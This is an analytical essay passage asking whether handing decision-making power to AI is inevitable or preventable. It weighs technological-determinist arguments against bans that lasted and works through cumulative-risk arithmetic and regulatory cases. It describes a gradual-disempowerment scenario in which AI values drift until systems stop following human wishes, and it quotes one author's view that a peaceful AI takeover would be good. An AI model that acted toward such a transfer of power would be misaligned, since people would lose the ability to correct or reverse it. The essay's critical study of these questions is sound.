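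The answers on competition are also relevant to the two lenders. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from a race between developers at 16.6 per cent if practices stayed as they were, and at about 7 per cent with precautions. They evidently thought competitive pressure was dangerous and ordinary measures could greatly reduce the danger.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts specialised in AI risk and had no proven record in forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Five years is also short for a process that could take decades. "Catastrophe" included either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from loss of agency is not a 5 per cent chance that people will permanently lose control.

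## Whether the handover can be prevented or only delayed

A technological determinist would tell the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues that precautions can only delay the handover, because laws can affect when a technology arrives but not whether it does.

### The case for inevitability

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, have put this view unusually plainly. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has four premises:

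1. People discover technologies more than they design them. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, someone soon takes the next step. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium, and neither knew of the other's work.
2. Isolated societies arrive at the same solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, as Spain did, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.
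3. Bans fail when a technology offers a large advantage that nothing else can provide. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.
4. Full automation offers such an advantage. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody in them. Companies and countries that insist on human workers will fall behind.

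Barnett and colleagues conclude that someone will build AI that replaces workers entirely, and that the only choice is whether to speed this up or wait for others to build it. They also think people should welcome this, because it could bring great wealth and cures for diseases, but they spend only a few lines on that claim.

They discuss two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that governments were able to restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams supply electricity at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. They accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but a country that cloned people would wait decades for any benefit, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

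The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. The invitation is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument, since a company can profit from a true prediction.

### Discovery and convergence

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no particular inventor was necessary, but weaker evidence of how quickly an invention follows once it becomes possible. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. But the journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) that enough computing power for GPT-2, an earlier model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI used it. Nobody had known whether training such a model was worthwhile. The historical record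 of simultaneous inventions is also lopsided, because historians cannot count the possible inventions that nobody made.

The evidence from isolated societies is weaker. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations invented independently. Drago examines this example in a reply, *Technocalvinism*. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and built long raised roads, but they had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed them.

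Europeans brought carts to Mexico, so the use of wheels there today shows that a useful technology spreads after contact. It doesn't show, as a determinist might argue, that every society develops the technology independently. This distinction is less reassuring for AI, because researchers and companies around the world now read the same papers and hire the same people, so one successful inventor may be enough for the technology to spread.

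Other critics stress how much can depend on local circumstances or on one person. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much less useful for a script with thousands of characters than for the Latin alphabet. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and didn't report an attack.

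The printing example mostly concerns timing, since printers everywhere eventually used type. Petrov's decision is harder to reconcile with determinism. If he had reported an attack and the Soviet Union had retaliated, there might have been no advanced economy left to develop anything.

### Bans that lasted

In 2024 Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, reviewed *Wired* magazine's coverage of human cloning. After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research, and other governments took similar steps. For the next five years, *Wired* regularly told its readers that human clones were coming anyway. Richard Seed, a physicist who planned to clone someone, wrote in the magazine in 1998 that if he didn't do it, somebody else would. A cover story in February 2001 predicted the first clone within twelve months. The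 head of a company with a claim to a cloning patent told the magazine he had no doubt that someone was already cloning a person.

More than twenty years later, there is still no confirmed human clone. Karpf thinks the predictions relied on a false picture of science, in which a lone genius breaks the rules. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A team trying to clone a person would have needed money, a laboratory and years of lying to its university's ethics board, and every member would have risked their career.

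This explanation is compatible with Barnett and colleagues' explanation. Cloning was difficult and would have brought little benefit for decades, so fairly modest restrictions were enough. Cloning is a poor guide to how well a ban on AI would work, because companies already earn a great deal from AI. It is more useful as a reason to doubt people who say that nobody can stop a technology, especially if they hope to sell it.

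Lovely lists restraints on technologies with more immediate advantages. Most of the world has agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons. Governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes they began, and the world now has less than a fifth of the warheads it had in 1986. The history of nuclear weapons is therefore evidence for both sides. Barnett and colleagues are right that treaties did not keep these weapons from existing, but governments have greatly influenced how many there are and who has them.

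Drago objects that the theory can explain away any such case. If a ban succeeds, a determinist can say that the technology wasn't decisive. He also notices that the essay narrows its claim from technologies in general to those with an overwhelming advantage. This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues use history. Their prediction about AI is more specific, because they say in advance that full automation is decisive, but they give no date by which its absence would count against them.

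### Choosing what comes first

Even if people will eventually build every useful technology, they may be able to choose the order. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power while fossil fuels were still cheaper, and costs fell as production grew. He wants investors to do the same for AI that helps people with their work instead of replacing them. His suggestions include a personal AI trained on what one individual knows, cheap models that people run on their own hardware, and powerful systems for narrow scientific problems. His company, Workshop Labs, is building the personal AI, so he also has a commercial interest.

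Drago thinks the work has to start now, because companies will make tools for ordinary people only while those people have money to spend. He doesn't promise it will succeed. The comparison with energy also has a weakness. Solar power does the same job as coal power, so the cheaper source can win. A tool that needs a worker always carries the cost of the worker, so it will lose to full automation unless the worker adds something customers will pay for. Drago also relied partly on AI agents being unreliable, which was a better argument in 2025 than it is now.

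Choosing which AI systems come first could still matter a good deal. If software that detects cyberattacks arrives before software that carries them out, hospitals and power companies can prepare. A country will also be better off if it develops good ways to check AI decisions before it automates its courts.

### How belief in inevitability affects the race

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine why people expect AI to transform society, and distinguish those who think this likely from those who think it certain. Long-range forecasts have a mixed record on every side. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. The sceptical forecaster Theodore Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

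According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who thinks human-level AI is coming soon has to defend three claims: that machines can be intelligent and people can recognise it, that the patterns of past change will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51 per cent sure of all three. Recent progress has made the first claim much easier to accept, but anyone who calls the outcome certain still has to be certain of all three.

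Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and governments have a strong reason to build human-level AI first if they expect it to arrive whatever they do. The AI Now Institute similarly complains in *The AGI Mythology* that constant talk about the arrival of human-level AI makes the industry's present course look unavoidable. In the example of the two lenders, fear of starting a race might stop both from dropping human review, but not if both were convinced that human review would disappear anyway.

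Drago and Lovely both ask why people who think the outcome is fixed spend so much effort persuading others. This is a weaker objection, because someone who is sure a vaccine is coming can still work to get it a year earlier.

### From building AI to giving it authority

Even if all four premises are true and machines can do every job in thirty years, people would not necessarily have lost control of the decisions. The premises concern what companies will build and what it will be able to do. A takeover also requires that people let AI make important decisions and can no longer take that power back. A city could run all its buses without drivers while its council still chose the routes, set the fares and had the power to replace the supplier.

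Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference between having a technology and letting it decide. The countries that built them could have connected them to automatic launch systems, but Petrov was able to stop a false alarm because the Soviet Union had left a person to judge it. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a statement is easy to make and hard to verify, but it draws the same distinction.

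The Mechanize essay doesn't explain why full automation would make a takeover more likely. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis could supply that explanation, but Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that the outcome is inevitable, so adding their argument to the essay doesn't show that it is certain.

Barnett had described this step himself in a 2023 online comment about how he thought AI was most likely to go wrong. In his scenario, people automate more and more work until their own labour is worth little, and then retire. They hand real power to AI systems and keep only their titles. The systems' values slowly drift until the systems stop following human wishes. He called this somewhat likely and very bad, and said he wasn't sure what to do about it. But he put the chance at no more than 50 per cent, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the danger and work out how to avoid it.

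The 2025 essay mentions neither the danger nor this way of avoiding it. A critic accused Barnett of forgetting his own arguments against inevitability. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than it seemed. In another comment from 2023, he had said that a peaceful AI takeover would be good. He objected to AI systems seizing power by force, but much less to people transferring it to them through law and trade. In April 2024, he had also written in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that his views made him less likely to support heavy regulation of AI. That was a year before Mechanize launched, so the company probably doesn't explain the change.

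This debate is partly about what counts as a bad outcome. Commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* in 2024, Barnett objected that "disempowerment" could describe a world in which people receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live very well. He expects welfare payments, investments and charity to support people whose work has lost its value. Drago quotes Barnett's estimate, from earlier in 2025, of a two in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within a hundred years. People in that position might be comfortable, but somebody else could stop their income, and if they couldn't reverse that transfer of power, it would still be a takeover even if it happened peacefully.

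People could also hand over decisions without meaning to. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined the old fear that technology has escaped human control. He was wary of the idea that machines follow laws of their own, but he thought people often adopt a system for one purpose and then change their purposes to suit it, which he called *reverse adaptation*. For example, a hospital might buy software to save doctors time and end up judging them by whatever the software records.

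Winner also suggested disconnecting a technology for a while to see what people can no longer do. A welfare agency, for example, could work without its risk score for one month a year and retrain its staff if they couldn't manage.

A determinist can accept much of this. *Water Above the Ocean*, which agrees that technology largely shapes society, points out that water runs downhill but lakes and glaciers can hold it for a very long time. It also compares how countries left the British Empire. The empire was going to end, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. So even if full automation is coming, it matters how a society gets there.

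### What "only delayed" means

The difference between delay and prevention becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Suppose that in every year that begins with people still in control, there is a 2 per cent chance of a handover that nobody can reverse. The chance of getting through 35 years without one is 0.98 multiplied by itself 35 times, or about 0.49. The total risk is therefore about 51 per cent. More generally, if the yearly risks are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, then

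total risk after *n* years = 1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ).

The table compares a few cases. All the numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true yearly risk.

| Yearly risk | After 35 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for ever | 51% | 87% | 100% |
| None for ten years, then 2% for ever | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| 2% for ten years, then half as much in each new decade | 31% | 33% | 33% |
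| None for ten years, then 1%, halving each decade | 15% | 18% | 18% |

A pause can help prevent a handover if people use the time to reduce the risk fast enough. A ten-year pause that changes nothing else only moves the danger ten years into the future, which is what people mean when they say that a handover can only be delayed. But if the yearly risk starts at 2 per cent and halves every decade, the chance that a handover ever happens is about 33 per cent. If people also use a ten-year pause to bring the starting risk down to 1 per cent, that chance falls to about 18 per cent.

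The yearly risk falls fast enough if the risks for all future years add up to a finite number. The total risk then stays below 100 per cent, as long as no single year's risk is 100 per cent. If the yearly risk starts at 2 per cent and halves each decade, the yearly risks add up to 10 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …) = 40 percentage points. The total risk is a little lower than that because an irreversible handover can happen only once.

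A risk that falls more slowly may still add up to certainty, but take so long that it isn't worth worrying about. If the risk were 2 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the cumulative risk would approach 100 per cent, but it would take several hundred trillion years to reach 50 per cent.

The yearly risk could also rise as AI improves and people depend on it more. If it started at 2 per cent and doubled every decade, the total would reach about 90 per cent after 35 years. We can't tell from the arithmetic which case we are in, but it does follow that a determinist has to prove that nothing people do can bring the yearly risk down fast enough. The history of aluminium and the telephone has little bearing on that. It would be more useful to know whether people can still take decisions back. A system that its owners withdraw, as Amsterdam did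 with its welfare model, adds nothing to the total, because the formula counts only handovers that nobody can undo.

### Laws on feeds

Some attempts to restrain AI change how much authority a system has, while others change only how many people use it or how fast the technology grows. The EU's Digital Services Act slightly reduces the authority of recommendation systems by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that isn't based on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will like).

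Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but they put users back on the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta, which owns both, to remember the user's choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had brought the case shortly before a national election. The order gave Dutch users control over their default feed, but it didn't change the profiled feed itself, and people who never open the settings would notice no difference.

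A case about addictive design could go further. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the same law with features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. Limits on scrolling would mainly reduce the time people spend on the app. If the Commission also made TikTok change how it recommends videos, a public body would be helping to set the system's objective.

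### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia tried to reduce social media use directly. Since 10 December 2025, it has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation by the regulator, eSafety, compares children's habits just before the ban with those about three months later. It reports that the share with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. Use fell less, from 86 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. Use can fall less than account ownership because children can watch some platforms without an account.

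FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026) reports that most of the children were using social media as often as before, and that their parents had become less aware of what they did there. These early findings come from 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, according to Internet Retailing. Some reports describe a survey of more than 4,000 families, which is the size of the whole two-year project.

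Later evidence is similar. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was about the same as in a group surveyed in February 2024. iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports Meta's claim that the ban affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year. Both reports can be true, because a teenager who loses one account can open another.

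The regulator blames this on the companies' weak age checks, whereas a determinist might conclude that bans can't stop the technology. A government can demand better checks and fine companies that don't provide them. A ban may also have to remove enough children from an app before it has much effect. An Australian teenager whose friends are all still online is in much the same trap as the American students on TikTok, so a ban that removes a tenth of children may change very little, while one that removed nine-tenths might make the rest lose interest.

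Even a successful ban would have left the ranking unchanged for everyone aged 16 and over. It would have reduced the number of people the feeds influence, without giving the remaining users any more say over the feeds.

### Slowing the growth of AI

Residents can also refuse to host the data centres that AI runs on. A town that votes against one keeps out the noise and the demand for power and water. If enough towns do the same, companies will have to pay more for computing power or build elsewhere. But the vote doesn't change what existing AI systems are allowed to decide, so a court that already uses a risk score can keep using it in the same way.

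National limits on the most powerful models could have more effect. Lovely points out that training such models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies make. In The Guardian, he describes rules that would apply only to developers who can spend more than $100 million on a single training run. Keep the Future Human proposes hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability at roughly the human level. Such limits would also not reduce the authority existing systems have, but they could weaken the pressure to give more authority to new ones.

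AI developers could agree to slow down together, so that none of them falls behind by pausing alone. American antitrust law makes this risky, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Supporters of an exemption argue that companies can't even discuss a pause safely without one. Opponents fear that the largest companies would use it to protect themselves from new rivals. A law that slowed every developer would avoid much of this dispute, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

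A joint two-year slowdown would, by itself, delay the danger by two years. To reduce the danger, governments and companies would have to use that time for work that competition discourages, such as checking that they can still switch AI systems off and training people to do jobs without them.
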